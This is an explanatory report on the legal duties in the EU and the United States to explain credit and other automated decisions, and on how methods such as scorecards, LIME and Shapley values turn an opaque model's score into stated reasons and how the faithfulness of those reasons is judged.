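# Explaining opaque machine learning models to meet legal duties: the technical difficulties

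## What the law requires to be explained, and why some models resist it

Machine learning models now help to decide who receives a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than rules written by hand. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require the lender, employer or authority that uses one (the decision maker) to explain its decisions to the people they affect. The oldest of these duties date from the 1970s, when a loan officer or a short table of points produced the decision and the reasons were easy to find. Many current models pass a person's data through thousands of numerical steps, which makes it hard to give reasons for their output. Explainable AI, a branch of computer science, develops methods that try to supply those reasons afterwards.

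### One loan refusal

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. The bank's software collects facts about her: monthly income, existing debts, months in her present job, late payments in the past two years, and age of her oldest account. Each of these is a feature. From the features, the model computes a score, here an estimated 13% probability that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses everyone whose score is above 10%, so it refuses her.

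The model learned the relation between late payments and default in training, not from a rule written by the bank. An algorithm went through the records of, say, 200,000 earlier loans with known outcomes and adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fitted those outcomes well. The algorithm can use any feature that helps predict default, so a feature can raise the score even if it does not cause default and a banker would not consider it a reason.

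The form of the model determines what the bank can tell her. The traditional form is a scorecard. Everyone starts with 500 points; her income adds 60, her oldest account 45 and her time in the job 10, and two late payments take away 55. Her total is 560, below the 580 needed for a loan. Without the late payments, she would have had 615 points and got the loan. She or a clerk can check this on paper. A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Another example is a single short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a decision.

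A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees. With 500 trees of six questions each, her application passes through up to 3,000 questions, and the number of late payments may come up in hundreds of them, alongside different questions each time. A deep network passes the features through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Even a very small network, with 20 features, two layers of 100 units and one output, has 12,301 parameters. Both are opaque models, meaning that the path from input to output is too complex for a person to follow.

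A model can be opaque in this sense even when nothing about it is secret. The bank can print all 12,301 numbers, and they describe completely and exactly how the bank reached the score, but nobody would accept anything in the printout as a reason.

Features in an opaque model also interact. For example, a model might raise the estimated risk from 8% to 13% only when an applicant has at least two late payments and has spent less than two years in her job. The woman meets both conditions. Removing the late payments would lower her risk by five percentage points, and so would giving her a longer job history. Each factor accounts for the whole difference, but there are only five points to divide between them, so somebody has to choose a convention for dividing them. A scorecard avoids this problem because each factor adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. Where the law requires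 the "main reason" for a decision, there may not be one if the model has strong interactions.

An explanation can concern one decision or a whole model. "Across all applicants, late payments count most" describes the whole model, and it may be true but useless to an applicant who has never paid late. To explain a single decision, a bank can use an interpretable model and read the reasons directly from it. Or it can keep its opaque model and run a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a ranking of the features that raised the applicant's score. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

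### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, covers automated decisions through its rules on personal data. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) preserves at least the person's right to human intervention, to state their point of view and to contest the decision.

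Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble and creates no duty of its own. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person may ask the controller, the body responsible for the processing, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and expected consequences of the processing. That wording could mean a paragraph about credit scoring in general or a full account of why one applicant was refused credit. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have narrowed its meaning considerably.

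The earlier case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), settled who owes the information. SCHUFA, a private German agency, sells estimates of how likely consumers are to pay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients took the decisions. The court rejected that last argument. Article 22 applies when there is a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges held that, on those facts, producing the score is itself the decision.

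The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not have the information. The judgment thus puts the duty on the party that holds the model, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges did not say how strongly. The finding about "almost all cases" made the question easy here, but a bank that weighs a bought-in score against its own data could argue that it does not draw strongly on the score.

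The later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, settled much of what the information must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. This did not match the profiling behind the refusal, which had rated her as unable to afford the 10-euro contract.

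The Vienna court that had to enforce her right asked an expert what the company should hand over. According to the judgment on the case-law database BAILII, the expert listed the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

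The CJEU answered more generally that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the result. Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the operations does not release the controller from its duty. The court mentioned in passing that it might suffice to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, and it left disputes about trade secrets to the supervisory authority or the competent court.

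The words "actually applied" make this requirement demanding. Dun & Bradstreet had given an account of a procedure, but the judges held that if a different profiling had led to the refusal, the company must explain how that result came about and why it differs from the one it had disclosed. A plausible account of how scoring generally works is not enough. The expert's list, with its factors, intervals and fixed values, describes something close to a scorecard, and neither judgment discusses a tree ensemble or a deep network. It therefore remains open whether an approximate, post-hoc explanation of an opaque model describes the procedure "actually applied" or only something that resembles it.

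The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to check whether it is true. The answer, as BAILII reproduces it, contains no such requirement. The judges pointed instead to her separate right to check that the personal data are correct. So the explanation has to be true, but Article 15(1)(h) gives the recipient no general right to the means of testing it.

### Newer European duties for credit and for high-risk systems

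The GDPR right applies only to decisions taken solely by automated means, so a bank may avoid it by having an employee confirm each refusal, at least if the employee exercises real judgement. The European Union has closed most of this gap for consumer loans. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", whether or not a person takes part. The consumer may then obtain "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness", which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She may also express her view and ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision.

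The directive treats all of this as human intervention, so a page of text that nobody at the bank can discuss with her would not serve its purpose. Under Article 18(9), the creditor must also tell a rejected applicant without delay about the rejection and, where applicable, about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the result. Article 18 also bars creditors from using special categories of data, such as health data, or information from social networks, and from relying on credit history alone. An explanation that names the inputs will therefore sometimes reveal a breach.

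Because a directive works through national law, member states had to adopt their own rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*. In Germany, the new rules also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. A shop can make these credit decisions within seconds at the checkout, with nobody present who could explain them.

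The AI Act, the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence, contains a broader right. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer, the Act's term for a decision maker, bases on what a high-risk system of a kind named in Annex III has produced. The annex lists sensitive uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits; Article 86 excludes its entry on critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. The explanation covers the whole decision, so an employer would have to explain how the model produced its ranking and how the recruiter used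 it.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Credit applicants will mostly rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. The Article 86 right should matter most to job applicants and benefit claimants whose cases a person decided with a model's help.

It is unclear whether Article 86 can be used yet. The amended Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless it states otherwise, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, lists no exception for Article 86. But the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Section 1 contains Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk. The amendment's recitals do not mention Article 86.

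The argument for the earlier date is that the legislature listed its exceptions with some precision and left out Article 86. A court can also check whether Annex III lists credit scoring. The argument for the later date is that Article 86 refers to a "high-risk AI system", and no system has that legal status without Article 6. Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, so a court that applied Article 86 today would have to ignore the exemption or borrow it from a provision that does not yet apply.

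Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation describes a grace period under which a system lawfully on the market before the cut-off date can stay in use without additional obligations as long as its design does not change. If that protects deployers as well as providers, many existing models could stay outside Article 86 even after 2027. The wording of Article 113 favours the view that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but a defendant could reasonably argue against this from the structure of the Act.

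The Sofia District Court has twice given the CJEU an opportunity to comment, both times in a dispute over a telecoms company's claim for unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the automatic calculation of his fees fell under Article 86. The CJEU's notice of the first reference, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists 17 questions, including whether a customer may learn which algorithm produced the invoice and whether a judge may demand the source code. Invoicing is a poor test because Annex III does not list it. The CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the judges dismissed the second request in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information. That order did not decide the first reference.

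The other reference, C-245/25, arose from a dispute between two insurers, after a court expert had prepared a report with software that generates automated results. One of its ten questions, as set out in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, is whether the expert must account for the algorithm behind every calculation. According to the commentary there, a yes would make proprietary software unusable in court, and a no would let the licence agreement determine how much anyone can explain. The Sofia court also asked whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier. EU Law Radar still listed the case as pending in August 2026. In May, before the amendment, Smith (2026) thought in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither reference could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet". Even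 a ruling in these cases might address only timing or admissibility, and not the content of the right.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American law covered credit decisions much earlier and imposes a narrower duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Creditors must also send this notice, called an adverse action notice, when they worsen the terms of an existing account. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. The duty is the same whether a person, a scorecard or a deep network made the decision.

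Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and to "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". It is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the creditor's internal standards or failed to achieve a qualifying score. So the bank in the example could not simply write that the applicant's estimated risk exceeded 10%.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a creditor gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", wording close to the CJEU's "actually applied". A creditor that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, and it must name the true factor even when the applicant will not see how it relates to credit, such as the age of a car. The creditor need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough without "too short". The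 commentary does not set a number of reasons, but it describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant and gives example methods for selecting them.

These rules work well together for a scorecard of ten factors, but less well for an opaque model that uses hundreds. If forty features contribute about equally to a refusal, any four of them account for only about a tenth of it. The creditor must then either send a long list, which is unhelpful according to the commentary, or call four factors principal even though they were no more important than the other thirty-six.

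In a circular of May 2022, the responsible agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), stated that the notice duty applies in full to complex algorithms, and that a creditor may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular also cautioned that post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and that the creditor has to be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, of September 2023, warned creditors against ticking the nearest item on the agency's sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

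Withdrawing the circulars did not change the statute or Regulation B, which they interpreted, and a CFPB rule of April 2026 left the notice duty in place. A creditor must still give accurate and specific principal reasons, and nothing in the regulation excuses one whose model is too complicated to yield them. The withdrawal did remove the agency's own statement that complexity is no defence, along with the only official American instruction that lenders validate their post-hoc explanations.

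Some states require explanations for more than credit decisions. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply if they use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or lending. On request, a business will have to explain in plain language the logic the technology used to process the consumer's information, and the outcome for that consumer. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they resemble the GDPR more than Article 86. California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law, so the rules are more likely to apply to employers.

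Colorado's 2024 statute on high-risk AI, as first enacted, combined the two traditions. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, and the type and sources of the data. It also had to offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the content of the law was still disputed. The 2024 wording therefore shows what a state may require, but it is weaker evidence of a settled duty.

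### The duties as technical demands

Together, these texts call for five properties that an engineer can try to build and test, but none specifies a method of explanation. Some of the properties conflict. A printout of all 12,301 parameters is perfectly accurate but unintelligible, while a notice with one short reason is easy to read but may leave out most of what happened. The sources also differ in emphasis. The American duty is strict about accuracy but requires little that would help a person contest the decision, whereas in the BAILII text of the Austrian judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let the person contest it.

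| Demand | Legal source | What the method has to deliver | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about the actual decision | GDPR: procedure "actually applied"; Regulation B: factors actually considered or scored | Reasons that match what the model, the threshold and any further rules did with this input | A plausible account of a procedure that did not produce the result |
| Specific to the person | GDPR: which of the person's data the controller used; Regulation B: specific reasons | A computation on the person's own feature values | A list of the features that matter most across all applicants |
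| Complete as to main reasons | Regulation B: no principal reason left out; AI Act, Article 86: main elements of the decision | A rule for what counts as a main reason, and a check that the omitted factors matter less | Four reasons that together account for a small part of the refusal |
| Intelligible | GDPR: concise, plain language; Consumer Credit Directive: clear and comprehensible | A few factors in terms that a layperson recognises | A formula, source code or a description of every step |
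| Usable for a challenge | GDPR, Article 22(3): right to contest; Consumer Credit Directive: right to a review | Enough detail to spot wrong data or a doubtful inference and put it to a human reviewer | A bare factor name such as "length of residence", which Regulation B accepts |

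## How a model's score is turned into a list of reasons

To comply with Regulation B, a lender has to turn a score into a short list of reasons. In the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a template for lenders that use credit scoring, the lender writes that the application did not earn enough points and lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". The template's four examples are insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see someone's credit record). To write this list, the lender must choose whom to compare the applicant with, divide the difference in score among her characteristics, decide how many characteristics to list, and describe them in words.

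### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

A lender builds a scorecard by cutting each characteristic into bands, such as no late payments, one, and two or more. For each band, an analyst computes a weight of evidence (WoE), which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) defines as

WoE = ln [ (g / G) / (b / B) ]

Here g and b are the numbers of past borrowers in the band who repaid and who defaulted, and G and B are the totals across all bands. Suppose 5% of borrowers who repaid had two or more late payments, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. The weight of evidence for that band is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39.

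The analyst then fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which gives each characteristic a coefficient. Multiplying the coefficient by the weight of evidence gives the characteristic's contribution to the log-odds of repayment, the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. The lender rescales these contributions into points and adds them up to a credit score, which it can convert back into a probability of default, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes. With a coefficient of 1 and 40 points per unit of log-odds, two late payments lower the score by 55 points, as they did for the woman who wanted to borrow 8,000 euros.

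A scorecard gives everyone in a band the same points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who uses 85% of her credit limit. A scorecard assigns that figure the same weight of evidence whether her file is fifteen years old with no missed payments or two years old with recent missed payments. This makes a scorecard rather crude, but it also lets the lender read the reasons directly from it.

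Even so, the points alone don't determine which reasons to give. The woman gained 10 points for time in her job, but most applicants may gain more. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes two acceptable methods. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. In the second, it uses the average of all applicants instead. The table applies both methods to her scorecard, with invented averages.

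| Characteristic | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 50 | +10 | 70 | −10 |
| Age of oldest account | 45 | 30 | +15 | 50 | −5 |
| Time in job | 10 | 25 | −15 | 35 | −25 |
| Late payments | −55 | −20 | −35 | −15 | −40 |
| Total, including the 500 starting points | 560 | 585 | −25 | 640 | −80 |

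Both methods rank late payments first and time in the job second. If the lender lists three reasons, though, the second method adds her income, which the first method counts as a strength. Both lists are accurate because the methods measure different things about her.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. That is hard to apply to an opaque model, which does not assign points to each factor and so has no average points to compare them with. The lender first has to construct something like these points. A feature attribution does this by giving each input a number for its share in the output.

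### An applicant whose factors interact

A small example shows why constructing that column is difficult. It comes from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and has four factors: short credit history (H), high utilisation (U), delinquency (D) and inquiries (I). Utilisation is the share of her credit limit that a person is using, and delinquency means missed payments. Each factor is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if she doesn't. The model's score is

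f = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I

A higher score means a higher risk of default. The score is the applicant's log-odds of default minus those of an approved reference applicant with none of the four problems. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A short history and high utilisation together add 4, but neither adds anything on its own.

The applicant has all four problems and scores 9.5. Suppose, as an addition to the original example, that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 6. If her utilisation had been low, or her credit history longer, she would have scored 5.5 and got the loan. Without the delinquency she would have scored 6.5, and without the inquiries 7, so the lender would still have refused her in either case.

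One could simply use these drops of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 as the shares. But they add up to 13.5, which is more than the score they are supposed to explain, because they count the joint effect of history and utilisation twice. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, each handle that joint effect in their own way. Neither comes with a guarantee of correctness, as Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) note in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*

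### LIME: a simple model fitted around one applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME. The method fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the opaque model near one input. It needs only the opaque model's outputs.

LIME first turns the input into a row of switches. A switch that is on stands for the applicant's own value, and one that is off stands for some replacement value. The program generates many variants of the applicant with some switches off and gets the opaque model's score for each. It then fits a linear model to these scores and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the real applicant. In symbols, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

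Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

The sum runs over the variants z. The squared term is the surrogate's error on a variant, and the weight π(z) shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the applicant x grows. The width σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to forbid surrogates with more than K features, where K is the most the reader can handle. The remaining coefficients are the explanation, and a lender could give the features with the largest adverse coefficients as its reasons. In 2016, explaining an ensemble of 1,000 trees with 5,000 variants took less than three seconds on a laptop.

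The original experiments used text and images, where switching off a feature means deleting a word or greying out a patch. A loan applicant's income can't be deleted in this way, so the lender has to choose a value to replace it. The lender also has to choose σ, and that choice determines the reasons for the four-factor applicant.

Suppose the program scores all 16 combinations of the four factors and uses the number of changed factors as the squared distance. With σ = 2, distant combinations still have considerable weight. The coefficients are about 2.25 each for history and utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so the reasons in a two-reason notice would be delinquency and inquiries. With σ = 0.5, nearly all the weight falls on combinations that differ from the applicant in at most one factor. The coefficients for history and utilisation rise to about 3.93 each, so those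 two would be the reasons instead. The coefficients for delinquency and inquiries stay the same because these factors do not interact with any others.

With the wider setting, the surrogate also gives the applicant a score of 8.73 instead of 9.5, so its coefficients do not account for the score that led to the refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user. Another objection is that the coefficients describe the model's behaviour close to the refused applicant, while a refusal letter has to explain how she differs from approved applicants, whose data may be very different from hers.

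### Shapley values: shares that add up

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. For a refused loan, the players are the factors, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference profile's score.

The calculation starts from the reference profile and switches one factor after another to the applicant's values, recording how much the score changes each time. The size of each change can depend on the order, so the calculation covers every possible order, and a factor's Shapley value is its average change. For factor i, the formula is

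φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, where s is the number of factors in S and n is the total number of factors. v(S) is the score of a profile with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

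For the short credit history in the example, the second bracket is 4 if S contains high utilisation and 0 otherwise. Four sets contain high utilisation: {U}, {U, D} and {U, I}, with a fraction of 1/12 each, and {U, D, I}, with a fraction of 1/4. These fractions add up to one half, so the Shapley value of H is half of 4, which is 2. Utilisation gets 2 by the same calculation. Delinquency always adds 3 and inquiries always add 2.5, so those are their Shapley values.

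| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in score if only this factor changes | New score | Decision with a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history (H) | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation (U) | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency (D) | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries (I) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | Refused |

The Shapley values add up to 9.5, exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that brought Shapley values into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP.

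They also proved that, among attributions that are simple sums of shares, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: local accuracy holds, an absent feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's regression gives the same values if its weights have a particular form. With four factors, for example, each variant with one or three switches on must count twice as much as each variant with two, and the surrogate must match the model exactly on both the applicant and the reference profile.

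The theorem gives a unique answer only once v(S) has been chosen, and choosing it means deciding what stands in for the absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes that choice as consequential. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the model's output over the values that the absent features might take, given the known features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different versions of the Shapley value give very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness result meaningless. Some versions give a share to features that the model doesn't use.

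Sundararajan and Najmi proposed baseline Shapley, which takes the missing values from one fixed reference profile, as in the calculation above. Every share is then relative to that profile. If the applicant and the profile have the same income, income gets a share of zero, even if that income is low.

In a scorecard, the factors don't interact, so a factor's baseline Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the reference's points. If the reference is the average of all applicants, this is the second example method in the commentary to Regulation B. A lender can therefore argue that Shapley values extend the regulator's method to models that have no points. The argument is good for models with weak interactions, but the commentary's two example methods offer no guidance where interactions are strong, because they require each factor to have its own score.

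### The Wells Fargo procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo turned this into a procedure for refusal letters. The lender picks a reference profile that the model would approve and measures the gap in log-odds between that profile and the refused applicant. It then groups closely related features into factors, computes a baseline Shapley value for each factor, and names the factors with the largest values. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

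The researchers demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, each with ten features. Their model was a neural network, constrained so that more missed payments, for example, could never lower the estimated risk. Without such constraints, the method could list a good record as a reason for refusal. The lender in the demonstration refuses everyone whose estimated probability of default is above 25%. The reference profile has the 75th percentile value of each feature and a default probability of 1.6%.

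One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. The age of her oldest credit account made up 59% of the gap between her and the reference profile, inquiries made up 36%, and balances and utilisation together made up less than 5%. The letter would therefore name credit age and inquiries. This result is very clear, even though nobody could read the network directly.

The list of reasons depends heavily on the reference profile. The gap between the applicant and the profile is 3.24 in log-odds, but she exceeded the refusal threshold by only 0.22. The shares therefore account for a gap about fifteen times as large as the margin by which she was refused. Nair and colleagues allow other references, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile near the threshold suits a refusal letter better, because the letter should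 show applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

Sudjianto and Burakov follow this approach in their 2026 study. (Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) They compare each refused applicant with 50 applicants whose risk is at or just below the cutoff and average the results, so the calculation is close to the commentary's first method.

### What gets lost on the way to the letter

Averaging over orders discards some information. A second model, 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5I, has no interactions but gives the four-factor applicant the same score of 9.5 and the same four Shapley values. Lower utilisation would get her the loan under the original model, but under the second it would only reduce her score to 7.5, which is still above the threshold of 6. She can't tell from the Shapley values which model refused her.

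In the original model, a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. She would have to fix both to get below the threshold. The notice leaves out history and utilisation, although a change in either alone would have been enough. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the record of her utilisation is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how much the score would drop if each one changed alone would solve this problem, but it can leave a major cause of a refusal off the list. Suppose the model adds 4 points for a short history, high utilisation, or both. If an applicant has both, changing only one makes no difference, so this ranking gives each factor zero. Shapley values would give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in Regulation B that settles how to treat such joint effects. They consider the Shapley ranking justified if "principal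 reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score difference, but harder to defend if the notice should help people find errors and improve their applications.

Grouping features into factors has a good technical justification. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so a hybrid profile with the applicant's balance and the reference's limit and utilisation describes a person who cannot exist. A model's output for such a profile means little. Grouping also prevents repetition. The second refused applicant in the Wells Fargo demonstration had missed payments, which the model measured in three ways. Without grouping, the two largest values both belonged to missed payments, and a letter with two reasons would have made the same point twice. With grouping, missed payments take 76% of the gap and credit age comes second with 30%. (The shares exceed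 100% because her balances counted in her favour.)

A drawback of grouping features is that the applicant can't learn from a group's name which feature mattered. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a large value for a group made up of limit, balance and utilisation does not distinguish a high balance from a low limit. The lender also can't calculate a group's Shapley value by adding up the values of its individual features, because the group's value generally differs from their sum. Grouping can also change the values of features outside the group. For the second Wells Fargo applicant, the value for credit age rose from 1.57 to 1.79 although credit age was not combined with anything.

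Grouping factors can also change the reasons. If the lender treats history and utilisation in the four-factor example as one factor, that factor gets the full 4 and ranks first. Delinquency comes second, so a notice that lists two reasons no longer includes inquiries. The lender decides how to group the factors before anyone applies, and applicants can't tell from the notice how it did so.

Cutting the list to a few reasons does little harm when a few factors make up most of the gap. Two factors made up almost 96% of it for the first Wells Fargo applicant, but for the four-factor applicant, delinquency and inquiries make up only 58%. Her lender could list all four factors, but a lender whose model has dozens can't do the same. The commentary doesn't define how large a share a factor needs to count as a principal reason. The cut also removes everything in the applicant's favour, so she doesn't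 learn which strengths partly offset the problem.

The same letter may also list key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a score from an outside agency to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if inquiries are among them. They explain the agency's score, not the lender's decision, so they can't replace the principal reasons. An applicant may well find it hard to tell the two lists apart.

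The last step is to put the factors into words. One of the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a checklist of stock phrases. Two of these fit the four-factor applicant: "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". If utilisation had been among her reasons, no phrase on the list would have fitted. The nearest is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which compares debts with income, not with a credit limit. Under the appendix, a lender may not tick the closest item, so it would have had to write its own reason under "Other".

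The applicant therefore receives only two phrases, without the values of 3 and 2.5, the reference profile or the threshold. She doesn't learn which missed payment counted or how many inquiries would have been acceptable, and Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her.

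## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and how that is measured

The letter to the four-factor applicant lists delinquency and inquiries as the reasons for her refusal. Regulation B requires accurate reasons, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", but neither specifies how to check an explanation against an opaque model. Computer scientists call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model did with a given input. They have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness, and the same letter can count as faithful under one measure and unfaithful under another.

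### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, a distinction they took from earlier work. One example is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones written by people. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model computed. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads one next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

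Credit refusals carry the same risk. "Late payments" sounds like a good reason to almost anyone, whether or not the model used them. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the legislative history of the American notice duty shows that Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. The duty can only have that effect if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise, a lender could give a harmless reason for a refusal that really depended on the applicant's race.

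Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore tests only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people make better decisions. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

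Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. It is easy to measure by running both on the same cases and counting how often they agree. But a surrogate can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a lender's model, unknown to the lender, refuses everyone with at least two late payments and ignores everything else. The surrogate refuses everyone who uses more than 90% of her credit limit. Of 1,000 applicants, 190 meet both conditions, 790 meet neither, 10 have only the late payments and 10 have only the high credit use. The surrogate agrees with the model on 980 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%. Yet the model never used credit use as a reason, so an applicant who paid down her credit card because of the surrogate's explanation would be refused again.

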